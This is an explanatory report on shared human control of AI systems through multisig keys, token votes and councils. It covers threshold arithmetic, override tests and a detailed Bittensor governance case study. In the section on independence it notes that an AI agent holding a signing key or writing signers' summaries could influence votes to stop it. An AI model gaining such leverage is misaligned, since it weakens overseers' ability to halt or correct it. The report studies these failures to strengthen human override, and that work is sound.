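# Shared control of AI systems through multisig keys, token voting and committees, and how it fails

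## How several parties can share control of an AI system

In multi-principal control, several people or bodies share authority over one system under a fixed rule. A principal is a person or body with authority to instruct or overrule the system. The rule may require three of five key-holders to sign before a payment leaves an account, let the holders of a digital token vote on each change, or leave decisions to a named committee. In AI, such rules now apply to Bittensor (a decentralized network with a committee of three key-holders), the boards of some AI companies, and some AI agents with their own wallets. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending payments or running code, without a person approving each step. Researchers have also proposed AI chips that would need several signatures to run.

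Many of the tools for sharing control come from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it. Whatever the blockchain itself records and enforces is on-chain, and everything else is off-chain.

The simplest reason to split control is to guard against theft. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes a private key, the secret number that authorizes transactions, as a bearer asset: whoever has it controls the money, and nobody can reverse a transaction once the blockchain has finalized it. If a single key controls the account, one infected laptop is enough to lose everything. A single key also lets its rightful owner misuse the system alone. If the account requires several keys, a thief has to steal more than one, and a dishonest insider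 needs accomplices.

Who controls a large AI system is also a question of legitimacy, because such systems affect far more people than own them, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They see room for community control over the values a model should follow, the data for its later training and the safety thresholds before release, but very little over technical choices such as how many layers a network has. AI companies have run experiments in community control, but according to Allen and colleagues, none has meaningfully adopted the results, and the companies have little commercial incentive to give up control.

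Splitting control can make an AI system harder to stop. If changing the system requires five people to agree, so does stopping it, unless the designers provide another way. It therefore matters how much human override each arrangement leaves, meaning people's practical ability to stop, correct or reverse what a system does, in time and against its current course.

### From proposal to execution

A multisig (short for multi-signature account) is an account that acts only when at least k of its n key-holders sign, written k-of-n. The key-holders are its signers. The procedure in Aptos' *multisig account* documentation, written for the Aptos blockchain, is typical:

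1. One owner creates a transaction, and the blockchain stores it under a number.
2. The other owners look up that number and approve or reject.
3. Once k approvals are in, any owner can execute the transaction.

The first owner may store the whole transaction or, to save fees, only its hash, a short fingerprint computed from it. If the owner stores only the hash, the other signers have to get the transaction's contents from somewhere else to know what they are approving.

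In the multisig software Safe, the owners can add or remove members or change the threshold through an ordinary transaction that enough current owners have approved, according to the Safe Foundation. A threshold of k therefore protects only against groups of fewer than k signers, because any k who act together can expel the rest or lower the threshold to one.

Token voting opens the decision to a much larger group. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that manages its funds or rules through smart contracts and votes. Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which each person's votes are proportional to the tokens they hold, borrow or have delegated to them. OpenZeppelin, a company whose contract code many DAOs build on, describes a four-step process: propose, vote, queue, execute.

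Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal that includes the change. Holders then vote for or against it, or abstain. The proposal succeeds if more votes are for than against and enough votes come in to reach the quorum, the minimum number needed for a result to count. Under OpenZeppelin's default rule, only votes for and abstentions count toward the quorum. In a DAO with one million tokens and a quorum of 4%, or 40,000 votes, a proposal with 25,000 votes for, 10,000 against and 16,000 abstentions passes with the support of 2.5% of all tokens.

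A successful proposal then usually waits in a timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution. According to Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor* documentation, the delay is usually two days, so that users who think the proposal is malicious can withdraw their money before it takes effect. The delay protects them only if the timelock contract itself holds the assets and executes the proposal, as it does in OpenZeppelin's design. This safeguard carries over to AI only in part, because people affected by an AI model's decisions have no deposit to withdraw.

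Some DAOs add a person or group who can step in during that wait. OpenZeppelin offers an optional proposal guardian who can cancel a proposal at any stage. The more common form is a security council, a small multisig group that can pause a system or cancel a vote in an emergency. Allen and colleagues report that many DAOs vote off-chain to avoid fees, and that trusted signers often manage the treasury through a multisig. When a vote has no automatic effect, a handful of signers decide whether to carry it out.

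Committee members hold an office, with or without a key. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes such delegated bodies as councils with limited emergency powers, often with a written mandate and a duty to report afterwards. The founders or voters first set the mandate. When something goes wrong, someone alerts the members, who review the evidence and decide what to do, and a person with technical access carries out the decision. At Radiant Capital, a crypto lending service, attackers who had compromised hardware wallets began a $50 million theft at 15:46 UTC one day in October 2024. Radiant's council had paused the service on every affected blockchain by 17:40 and removed the compromised signers by 22:10.

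Radiant's council could act on the contracts directly, but a company board that decides to withdraw a model depends on employees to do it, so the decision takes effect only if they are willing.

Elem and Talmon also compared how long each arrangement takes. In 52 interventions with verified details, mostly against thefts from crypto services, fixed sets of key-holders contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes, delegated bodies in 60 to 90 minutes, and votes in days to weeks. Average containment was highest for votes, at 88%, compared with 54% for delegated bodies and 38% for key-holders. But only five of the cases involved votes, and these were mostly recoveries of money that someone had already frozen, so the figures don't show that slow deliberation works better. The timings are more useful for AI, since it takes about as long to wake up and convene seven people whatever they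 are in charge of.

### What a key opens

Controlling an AI system means controlling several separate things. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent on a blockchain as five components: an identifier, a set of keys, a list of capabilities, a reference to the underlying AI model, and a level of autonomy. The paper's permission policy allows or denies each transaction the agent submits, depending for example on a spending limit or an expiry date. The policy does not change the model that produced the transaction.

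Overriding an AI agent depends on who controls its money, its code and prompts, its model's weights, and the computers it runs on. A multisig over the agent's accounts can block payments. Its code and prompts (the standing instructions the model receives with each task) are kept in a repository or on a server, and whoever can edit them controls them. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, usually stored as a file that anyone with a copy can run. The owner of the computers, perhaps a cloud company, can switch them off.

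Suppose an agent trades on behalf of a DAO, and any five of seven signers can control the DAO's treasury. They can cut off the agent's funds but can't rewrite its prompt, so it will keep composing trades and posting messages without money. The developer who can edit the prompt can't recover a payment the agent has already made. A cloud company can shut down the server, but this doesn't affect the treasury, and someone can start another copy of the agent on another machine. If the weights are public, no vote or signature can make them private again. These forms of control stay separate only if the keys and systems behind them are kept separate. If the agent's private key is stored unprotected on the server, whoever runs the server also controls the money.

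When a DAO's token holders vote on a smart contract, the result can change the code automatically. Allen and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for an AI model that runs off-chain. They suggest making developers put down a deposit, which they lose if they can't prove that they trained the model as the vote required. But methods for proving how a model was trained lag far behind what the largest models would need. Until those methods improve, token holders who vote on a model's training depend on the people who have the weights and the computers to carry out the result.

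### The arithmetic of k-of-n

How much protection does a second or a fifth key add? Let p be the chance that any one signer is in a given condition, say that an attacker has their key, and assume that the signers are independent of one another. The chance that at least k of the n signers are in that condition is

P = Σ C(n,i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = k to i = n

C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i signers out of n, and the rest of the term is the chance that exactly those i signers are in the condition. If each key has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker gets at least two of three keys with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

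The same formula gives availability when p is the chance that a signer is reachable in time, is willing to sign and still has a working key. The table uses illustrative values of 80% for this chance and 5% for compromise.

| Signatures needed | Attacker holds enough keys | Enough signers respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 85% |
| 7 of 7 | under 0.0000001% | 21% |
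| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 99.96% |
| 1 of 7 | 30% | 99.999% |

A five-of-seven scheme protects very well against theft but works only moderately well in an emergency, because the signers can't be assembled about one time in seven. Each lost key permanently makes it harder to assemble enough signers. According to *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), an m-of-n wallet survives the loss of n − m keys and the leak of m − 1. A five-of-seven wallet therefore survives two lost keys or four leaked ones, but losing a third key locks the remaining owners out for good. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) treats choosing the threshold as an optimization problem. Raising the threshold lowers both the attacker's and the owner's chances of access, and the best threshold depends on the difference between how steeply each falls. An owner who is prone to losing keys has to accept a lower threshold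 and more risk of attack.

If a human override requires five of seven signatures to stop an AI system, three signers can keep it running by refusing to sign. An attacker who wants the system to continue therefore needs only three keys. If the attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each key, the chance of getting three is 0.4%, more than 600 times the chance of getting five.

A designer can, however, set different thresholds for different actions, such as one signature to stop the system and five to restart it. As the bottom row of the table shows, a pause that any one of seven keyholders can trigger is almost always available, but there is a 30% chance that at least one key is compromised and could trigger a false pause. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a false pause would do. If the key can only pause the system, a thief who steals it can be a nuisance but can't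 take the money or change the code. Where false pauses would do serious harm, requiring two of seven signatures is a reasonable compromise, with a 4.4% chance that enough keys are compromised to trigger a pause and a 99.96% chance that enough keyholders are available to trigger one.

Several crypto systems use this asymmetry. Elem and Talmon cite Liqwid, a lending service whose members voted in March 2024 to give the core team a kill switch that needs only one signature and can halt part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes if its price data fails. Liqwid also has a slower guardian multisig that needs four signatures. In May 2025, after thieves took about $220 million from the Cetus exchange on the Sui blockchain, the validators (the operators who process a blockchain's transactions) froze $162 million by refusing to process anything from two addresses. The freeze only held the money in place.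 Moving it back took a formal vote, which passed with 90.9% of the stake in favour, and the funds then went into a 4-of-6 multisig.

Elem and Talmon give the reasoning as a formula for the expected cost of an emergency arrangement m:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] · (Time(m) · DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m)), summed over types of incident h

CentralizationCost is the trust users lose because a privileged power exists, even if nobody ever uses it. BlastRate is the disruption to bystanders when someone uses that power. The middle term, the damage done before a response, has the most effect on the result. At $100,000 of damage a minute, a 30-minute response costs $3 million and a three-day vote costs $432 million. Elem and Talmon caution that CentralizationCost and BlastRate are aids to thinking and hard to measure. They also count the disruption from a pause as a one-time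 shock, the same whether the pause lasts one hour or three. That seems doubtful for an AI service that a hospital or power company relies on, because a longer outage does more harm. A pause that lapses unless more signers renew it would limit the damage from a false alarm.

In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) uses the same binomial arithmetic to ask how much power a council should have over an automated system. He considers rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and rely on a proof system to guarantee the results. He gives each council member a 10% chance of "breaking", which covers both signing the wrong thing and failing to sign the right one. If four of seven members can overrule the proof system at will, the rollup fails whenever four or more break, which has a probability of 0.27%. If overruling takes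 six of eight members, the rollup fails when the proof system fails and at least three members are broken, or when at least six members break and force a wrong answer. The chance that at least three members are broken is 3.8%, and the chance that at least six are is 0.002%. With no council, the rollup fails whenever the proof system does.

On those numbers, the 6-of-8 council is the safest option if the proof system's chance of failure is between about 0.002% and 7%. A council with full control is safer above that range, and having no council is safer below it. The usual objection to the higher threshold is that six people may not sign fast enough to fix a critical bug, so Buterin would let any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks to give the others time to act. This delay power is easy to apply to AI. His argument for eventually removing the council is hard to apply because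 it requires an automated component with a known, tiny failure rate, and nobody can currently establish such a rate for an AI agent.

### One cause, many keys

All of these figures hold only if the signers are independent, and real signers rarely are. Buterin describes "common mode failures", in which council members may collude, or the same party may coerce them all or hack them all in the same way. Signers may also use the same wallet software, work for the same employer or rely on the same screen to check what they are signing.

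A small risk shared by all the keys can account for most of the total risk. If each key still has a 5% risk of its own, and there is also a 1% chance that a single event compromises all of them, the attacker's chance against five of seven becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000006. That is just over 1%, about 1,660 times the earlier figure. Against two of three it is 1.7%, so the four extra signers reduce the risk by less than one percentage point, and a hundred more could not bring it below 1%. Seven keys are exactly as safe as one if the only way to compromise any key is an event that compromises them all.

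Availability falls in the same way. If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause, such as a company retreat or a messaging outage, puts all seven signers out of reach at once, the availability of the one-of-seven pause drops from 99.999% to about 95%.

The usual remedy is to choose different kinds of people. In the 6-of-8 councils that Buterin discusses, at least three members must come from outside the main organization, which is enough to block any decision. He considers this helpful but "far from perfect". I think he is right, because outsiders protect against pressure from the employer but not against a flaw in software that everyone uses.

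### When the principals want different things

Shared control can also fail without a stolen key or an absent signer. When principals disagree, even honest ones have a reason to mislead the system about what they want.

An assistance game is a formal model in which a robot acts for one human without knowing at first what that human values, and learns it by watching. The human and robot share a goal, so the human gains by teaching honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves N people with different preferences and tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. Each person still cares only about their own payoff, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

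For example, two people might share a thermostat that averages their requests. Ana wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so if both are honest they get 22. But Ben can ask for 28, which brings the average to 24. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper with the same main title, derives the same rule for a common family of learning methods that match the average features of everyone's demonstrations. A strategic person multiplies their target by N, the number of people, subtracts the sum of what the others have shown, and demonstrates the result or the closest they can get to it. A computer can find this best response quickly, so the system can't rely on cheating being hard to work out.

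A real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters got it to produce racist remarks by sending it a huge number of extreme messages.

Better aggregation rules can't entirely remove the incentive to misrepresent preferences. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that, across a wide range of preferences, a procedure in which everyone always has a best strategy regardless of what the others do must either allow only two possible outcomes, let one person alone choose, or randomly mix procedures of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues find that this limit can be avoided when people demonstrate their preferences in ways that have real consequences for them. Someone who has to live in a 28-degree room while demonstrating a taste for heat will exaggerate less. If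 people care enough about these direct consequences, honesty becomes the best strategy under any rule. Caring less about them still helps. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when the direct consequences count as much as the outcome.

The exception for two outcomes matters for override. A vote on whether to stop or continue a system has only two outcomes, so under a simple majority nobody gains by voting against their real preference. A vote on what the system should aim for has many possible outcomes, and voters can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Shared control is therefore more reliable when principals vote on whether to halt a system than when they vote on its goals. Even a vote on halting can go wrong, because someone can buy votes, and principals who profit from the system may sincerely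 prefer to keep it running.

### Five tests of human override

Whether people can stop a system depends on more than the threshold. The five working tests here are for comparing cases. No regulator or standards body has issued them, and they don't cover the legal meaning of human oversight.

Reach is whether a control acts on whatever is doing the harm. In November 2025, the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours. As Elem and Talmon recount, the freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief could still sign approvals that let a different address move the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. An AI agent with a second wallet or server poses the same problem.

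The people who want to intervene also need authority, meaning that the system or its operators must obey them at that moment. Balancer, a crypto exchange, had given its older pools of funds a pause function that expired after a fixed period. That period had ended by the time of an attack in November 2025, so the team could pause only the newer pools.

Shared control is fast enough only if enough principals can be assembled before the harm becomes permanent. Some thefts finish within a single transaction, too quickly for any human signer to stop them. Allen and colleagues suggest automatic limits for agents on blockchains, such as spending caps and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it starts to spend abnormally fast. People can then take their time deciding whether to lift the suspension.

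Signers need information both to notice that something is wrong and to know what their signatures will do. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin network in March 2022 went undetected for six days, too long for a fast response to make much difference.

Principals are independent if each can fail, or refuse, separately from the others. StakeWise, a crypto service that recovered $20.7 million in November 2025, had an emergency multisig of seven stakeholders, only one of which was its own core team. The principals of an AI system should also be independent of the system they oversee. If an AI agent holds one of the keys, or writes the summaries the signers rely on, it has some control over the votes that could stop it.

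## Bittensor: three key-holders over a decentralized AI network

Bittensor is a blockchain that pays competing groups of people to train and run AI models. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, and the computer scientist Ala Shaabana founded it in 2019. The network consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or detecting deepfakes. It had 128 subnets in April 2026, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026), an article in the crypto publication Yellow. In each subnet, miners do the work, validators score it, and the blockchain pays both in newly created tokens, which Bittensor calls emissions.

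Bittensor's main token is TAO. Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha, and an owner who runs the subnet and takes a share of its emissions. People can stake TAO in a subnet by depositing it in the pool that backs the subnet's token. This steers more emissions toward that subnet, so stakers influence which AI projects get money. But staking carries no vote on the network's rules, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*.

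### Who holds the sudo key

Whoever controls Bittensor's sudo key can change any of the network's rules, including its code. According to Bittensor's *Governance* documentation (mid-2026), that power belongs to the Triumvirate, a multisig of three keys at the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor. Any two of the keys are enough to use it, and there is no on-chain voting. Blockworks reports that only the Triumvirate can pause or upgrade the blockchain, that its members are all foundation employees, and that the foundation has not disclosed their names. A Bittensor roadmap describes them as trusted developers appointed by the foundation who have held their keys since early in the network's history.

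The three members share an employer, so a single instruction or court order could reach all of them. Because nobody outside knows who they are, TAO holders can't judge whether the three are independent of one another or of the founders.

The signing procedure is fairly careful. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)*, the notice for an August 2026 upgrade, describes two approvals, the first from an automated build system and the second from the Triumvirate's multisig. Each member signs with a tool that first checks the proposed transaction against the blockchain. Anyone can also rebuild the code from its public source and compare the result byte for byte with the proposed upgrade. These checks protect signers from approving something other than the published code, although a signer who skips the rebuild has to trust the released file. They don't show whether the change is a good idea. The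 Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* shows that the Triumvirate was still signing upgrades this way later that month.

Control of the computers that run the chain is just as concentrated. Bittensor uses proof of authority, so only approved computers can add blocks. According to Blockworks, the Rao Foundation, which develops the core software, operates those computers. Steeves stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026 and is a core developer at the Rao Foundation. People at two foundations can therefore change Bittensor's code or stop the chain.

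Originally, one private key controlled everything. Bittensor then introduced a senate, which for a time served as a formal check on the Triumvirate by voting on its proposals. An attacker would have had to compromise a Triumvirate member and also control a majority of the senate's twelve seats. According to Bittensor's instructions for senators, a participant needed more than 2% of the network's total stake to join, and once the seats were full, a newcomer with more stake replaced the member with the least.

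Bittensor has since removed the senate vote and the code behind it, which took away the only formal veto held by people outside the foundation. Some sources still describe the old system. Yellow described the senate as voting on upgrades in April 2026, and Taostats' *Senate*, a page on a data site that covers the network, still did so in September. Blockworks' filing lists senate members in its table of the project's team, but states elsewhere that the senate no longer exists.

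### The 2024 halt

In July 2024, a theft showed how quickly a small group could stop Bittensor. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), a post-mortem by a team that builds on the network, traces the theft to a fake version of Bittensor's software. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload it on 22 May to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. The fake release, numbered 6.12.2, differed from the real software only in the file that handles wallets. It collected the unencrypted keys that control users' money.

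The thief waited 41 days to use them. According to the Opentensor Foundation's timeline, which the news site The Block summarized in *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the first thefts happened at 19:06 UTC on 2 July. The foundation noticed unusually many transfers at 19:26, and by 19:41 it had put the network's validators behind a firewall in "safe mode". The network could still produce blocks, but nobody could make a transaction, according to Rekt (2024), a publication about crypto thefts. The thief had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth about $8 million at the time, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* (2024).

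The halt came 15 minutes after detection and 35 minutes after the first theft, which is close to the median of about 30 minutes that Elem and Talmon found for fixed sets of key-holders. It was fast because the foundation could act directly on the machines that ran the chain, without a proposal or vote. The sudo key's threshold did little to prevent the theft or slow the response. The attacker never needed a Triumvirate key, since the false package took keys from users' own computers.

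The halt stopped every user's transactions, not just the thief's, and the foundation was still working to restore normal operation a day after it published the cause, according to Coinlive. The halt couldn't recover what the thief had already moved, although Manifold and another team trapped some of the money and kept the thief from using a bridge, a service that transfers tokens to other blockchains.

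The more serious limit for AI is that such a halt cuts off only the miners' income and the official record of their work. The miners could keep running or copying a model on their own computers.

### Covenant AI's exit

The company Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar for training models, Basilica for supplying computing power, and Grail for refining models after training. In March 2026 it finished Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model. More than 70 independent contributors had trained it over ordinary internet connections, with no central data center, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026). Training a model this way is hard because the computers must constantly exchange updates. Covenant's method compressed this traffic about 146-fold by sending only part of each update and storing each number in two bits, and it carried the resulting errors forward to correct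 later.

The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. This put it near Meta's 2023 model, LLaMA-2-70B. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called it a meaningful milestone but noted that the best models of 2026 were far more capable. TAO rose by about 90% in March.

Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced late on 9 April that the company was leaving Bittensor. He called the network "decentralization theatre". His main accusation was that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate in practice, deployed changes on his own and used the other members as legal cover. He also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own community channels, publicly declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens to pressure the company during the dispute.

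Steeves denied the specific charges. He said he had no special ability to suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his alpha in the three subnets because they weren't running and were burning nearly all their rewards, and that the sales affected emissions as anyone's would and came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting community members' criticism before restoring that power, and that Dare had declared his own channel obsolete. Steeves did not respond to the claim that he controlled the multisig, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

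The two accounts of the emissions overlap more than they seem to. Bittensor's payments follow the market, so a large holder can reduce a subnet's income without any key by selling the subnet's token. Steeves saw this as an ordinary trade that any investor has a right to make, while Dare saw it as coercion by the man who ran the network. The effect depends on the size of the sales, which is also disputed. Fish, who owns another subnet and defended Steeves, put them at roughly 5% of Steeves's holdings. He also said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given them to Dare for free and helped to fund them.

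Dare's conduct weakened his case with many holders. Within hours of the announcement, he sold his subnet tokens (alpha) for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million. Critics called the sale a rug pull, crypto slang for insiders cashing out and abandoning a project at its investors' expense. Yellow reports that he sold TAO itself, but the records TAO Daily cites fit a sale of alpha for TAO, since the wallet held about 37,213 TAO afterwards.

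TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, according to The Block. TAO Daily gives a low of $262, which would be a fall of 22%, and cites estimates that subnet tokens lost more than $300 million in value. The price is not evidence of who was right, because the accusation and the sale reached the market at almost the same moment.

An anonymous site called Tao Papers appeared the same day with a more specific allegation. It claimed that 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 had been proposed, first signed and deployed from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other signers had signed within minutes. These figures remain unverified. Yellow repeats them without citing any independent check, and BSCN, another crypto news site, attributes them to "multiple whistleblowers".

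Even if the figures are accurate, they have two possible explanations. A lead developer would naturally propose most upgrades, and colleagues who had already reviewed the code could sign quickly. The same pattern would appear if the others signed whatever Steeves sent them. The blockchain records who signed first and how soon the rest followed, but not who owns the computers or what the signers read. Better evidence would be a case in which the other two refused, or a public record of their reasons for approving.

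The undisputed facts support part of Dare's complaint. Two employees of one foundation can rewrite the rules that every subnet depends on, and a subnet owner who objects has no vote and no way to appeal. Covenant's only remaining option was to leave. It could take its work with it because it had published the model's weights under an open license, which also meant the Triumvirate could not control the model.

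After the dispute, Bittensor gained the direct power that Steeves had said he lacked. TAO Daily's *Bittensor's New Inference Layer Landed this Week* describes a new operation that lets the protocol disable emissions to particular subnets. If it runs through sudo, like other privileged operations, two signatures can cut off a subnet's income. This power is useful for stopping a subnet that produces something harmful, but it could also be used to punish a critic. To guard against such abuse, a commenter on the draft code for Bittensor's new governance system had proposed in February 2026 that any order to cut a subnet's emissions to zero should expire unless voters renewed it, and that the subnet should have a right of appeal.

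### Approval by silence

Bittensor plans to replace the Triumvirate's direct control with a two-stage procedure. A developer using the name l0r1s opened the proposal, *Governance* (l0r1s, 2025), in November 2025 and merged the code into a development branch on 9 June 2026. An earlier draft, *Governance V1* (l0r1s, 2025), left most of the right to submit proposals with foundation-controlled accounts. Few people outside the project took part in the redesign, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*.

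The new procedure is not in force. In a May 2026 roadmap, Steeves promised it for that summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lists releases up to version 481, in October 2026, and none of them introduces it. The sudo multisig therefore remains in charge. Blockworks cites a June 2026 roadmap in which Steeves aims for full decentralization by about December 2027.

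Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out how a change would pass:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits it.
2. The three Triumvirate members have seven days to vote. Two yes votes send it on. Two no votes reject it, and so does running out of time.
3. A review begins, in which up to 32 voters can speed the change up, slow it down or cancel it.
4. If the voters don't cancel it, the blockchain carries out the change automatically.

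Sixteen of the reviewers are the accounts with the most stake among the network's leading validators. Stake is averaged over time, so a newcomer needs about 30 days of history to qualify. The other sixteen are the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, excluding subnets less than 180 days old. Both groups change every 60 days. An account that qualifies for both gets only one vote, so there may be fewer than 32 voters.

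If at least 75% vote yes, the change takes effect in the next block, about 12 seconds later. If at least 51% vote no, it is dead. Both percentages refer to everyone entitled to vote, including those who stay silent. The software records the list of voters when the review opens and uses it as the denominator throughout, as l0r1s explains in the description of the code. The number of votes needed depends on how much the two groups overlap:

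| Eligible voters | Yes votes to speed up | No votes to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (no overlap) | 24 | 17 |
| 24 (eight hold both positions) | 18 | 13 |
| 16 (complete overlap) | 12 | 9 |

Three people, one proposer and two Triumvirate members, can therefore pass a change if the reviewers do nothing. If a Triumvirate member may also be a proposer, two people are enough. Stopping the change during review takes 17 of 32 voters, so it still passes with 16 votes against and none in favor.

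Low turnout, a common problem in token votes, makes cancellation even harder. If 20 of the 32 respond in time, 17 of those 20, or 85%, would have to vote no. If only 16 respond, they can't cancel anything even if they all agree. Under the default OpenZeppelin rules, by contrast, a proposal that nobody votes on fails for lack of a quorum.

Reviewers have little time to organize a majority. The review period starts at 24 hours and grows to at most two days as votes against the proposal come in. Taostats' *Governance* (2026) lists a flat 48 hours, which is the maximum in the official plan. Reviewers can start reading earlier, while the Triumvirate is deliberating, but two Triumvirate members who agree in advance could finish deliberating in minutes.

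Counting silence as consent makes frequent releases easier. Bittensor lists eleven releases in July and August 2026, about one every six days. If each had needed 17 yes votes from busy validators and subnet owners, repairs could have stalled because people were on holiday. But this pace also makes it harder for reviewers to study each change closely enough to object. Approval by silence would be safer for small repairs than for changes to the rules for controlling the network, but the plan uses the same procedure for both.

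The makeup of the review panel adds some protection. If the panel's large validators and subnet owners don't overlap, all sixteen validators together fall one vote short of cancelling a change, and they need at least eight subnet owners to speed one up. But the one-vote limit applies to accounts, so someone could hold several of the 32 votes by spreading several valuable subnets, or a large enough stake, over separate accounts, though this Sybil attack would be expensive.

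The Triumvirate would also largely control its own membership. Any change to add or replace a member must pass the same two stages, so any two members can block their own removal by voting no or letting the seven days run out. The February draft mentioned elections for these seats in a later phase, but the August plan describes them as appointed. Bittensor warns that the second stage does not check the Triumvirate at all until the review groups have members.

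The plan would make an emergency stop slower. An official order to pause the network would need a proposer, two Triumvirate members and then either 24 yes votes or a wait of at least a day. The merged code has no separate track for emergencies, so a pause would go through the same process as any other change. The thief of July 2024 took $8 million in 35 minutes. The operators of the approved computers could still halt the chain themselves, as they did in 2024. But Bittensor also plans to move to proof of stake, in which stakers choose who produces the blocks, and a halt might then require many operators to cooperate. A separate emergency pause that needed fewer approvals and lapsed unless the reviewers renewed it would keep some of the old speed.

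### Taking over a subnet with locked tokens

Since July 2026, token holders have also been able to take a subnet away from its owner. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) presents this as a way to make ownership contestable. Steeves had proposed the mechanism in his response to Covenant's exit, which TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday's Novelty Search* describes as the trigger for it. He argued that if owners locked up their tokens, investors would see them unlock the tokens before selling and could move their support to another team.

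Holders lock alpha in support of a particular hotkey, the key that a participant uses for day-to-day work on the network. The locked tokens gradually gain weight, which Bittensor calls conviction. Under the rule that took effect on 14 August 2026, ownership of a subnet at least one year old passes to the hotkey with the most conviction if

conviction of that hotkey > 18% × eligible alpha

Eligible alpha is the subnet's outstanding alpha, minus any that is protocol-owned or burned (permanently destroyed). Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains why the network changed the rule. Previously, the combined conviction of everyone on the subnet had to reach 10%, and then the hotkey with the most conviction won.

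Suppose a subnet has one million eligible alpha. The owner has 35,000 in conviction, a challenger has 40,000, and others have 25,000. Under the old rule, the total of 100,000, including the owner's own defensive locks, reached the threshold, so the challenger would have taken the subnet with only 4% of the tokens. Now the challenger needs more than 180,000 on a single hotkey, though allies can still help by locking their tokens in support of it.

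The change roughly doubled the price of a takeover. Bittensor calculated the cost for the 88 subnets that were old enough, and the median rose from 1,765 TAO under the previous rule to 3,915 TAO. Under the rule before that, it was 2,182 TAO. The number of subnets that someone could take for less than 1,000 TAO fell from 23 to 5. On 21 subnets, a challenger can't buy enough alpha from the trading pool in one purchase at any price.

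Owners have another large advantage because their locks count in full at once, while a challenger's conviction takes about 43 days to reach most of its full weight. Everyone can watch that conviction grow on the blockchain, so an attentive owner with enough tokens can wait until the challenge has nearly matured and then outbid it. When Bittensor published its figures in August, no challenger was ahead on any of the 88 subnets.

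The mechanism is better suited to replacing an absent owner than to stopping a harmful one. Six weeks is far too long if a subnet is already doing damage, and the owner can resist throughout. It would not have prevented Dare's sale, which took hours, unless his tokens had already been locked. It would, however, have let someone else claim the abandoned subnets afterwards.

A takeover also may not give the new owner working control of a subnet. Steeves has argued that validators can refuse to work with a hostile new owner, who would then have "a key but not a functioning mechanism", in the words of TAO Daily. This protects a subnet from a raider, but validators could also refuse to follow a new owner who wanted to shut down a harmful project.

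Some subnet builders object to the whole idea. A critic called Striker argued in a public discussion with Steeves that it punishes founders, who often keep only 9–12% of emissions after paying their backers and would now have to lock up tokens to keep control of their own work. He also thought owners could defeat the purpose of the locks, for instance by betting against their own token if Bittensor ever allowed short selling. One subnet owner told TAO Daily that taking over a cheap subnet might cost less than buying a new place on the network. The August rule makes that less likely, but five subnets could still be taken over for under 1,000 TAO.

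Bittensor set the threshold for replacing a subnet's owner at 18% to match the owner's reward, which was then 18% of the subnet's emissions. About two months later, the October release let owners choose any share up to 33%, but the published changes did not raise the threshold.

Token holders don't control the takeover rule either. The Triumvirate had to enable ownership transfers with a separate sudo transaction. An August upgrade then accidentally made takeovers cheaper, and Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026) records the upgrade that fixed the mistake the same month. The repair was quick because the Triumvirate could change the rule with two signatures. It could also do so during a takeover it wanted to prevent.

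## The Bybit theft: when the signers approve what they cannot see

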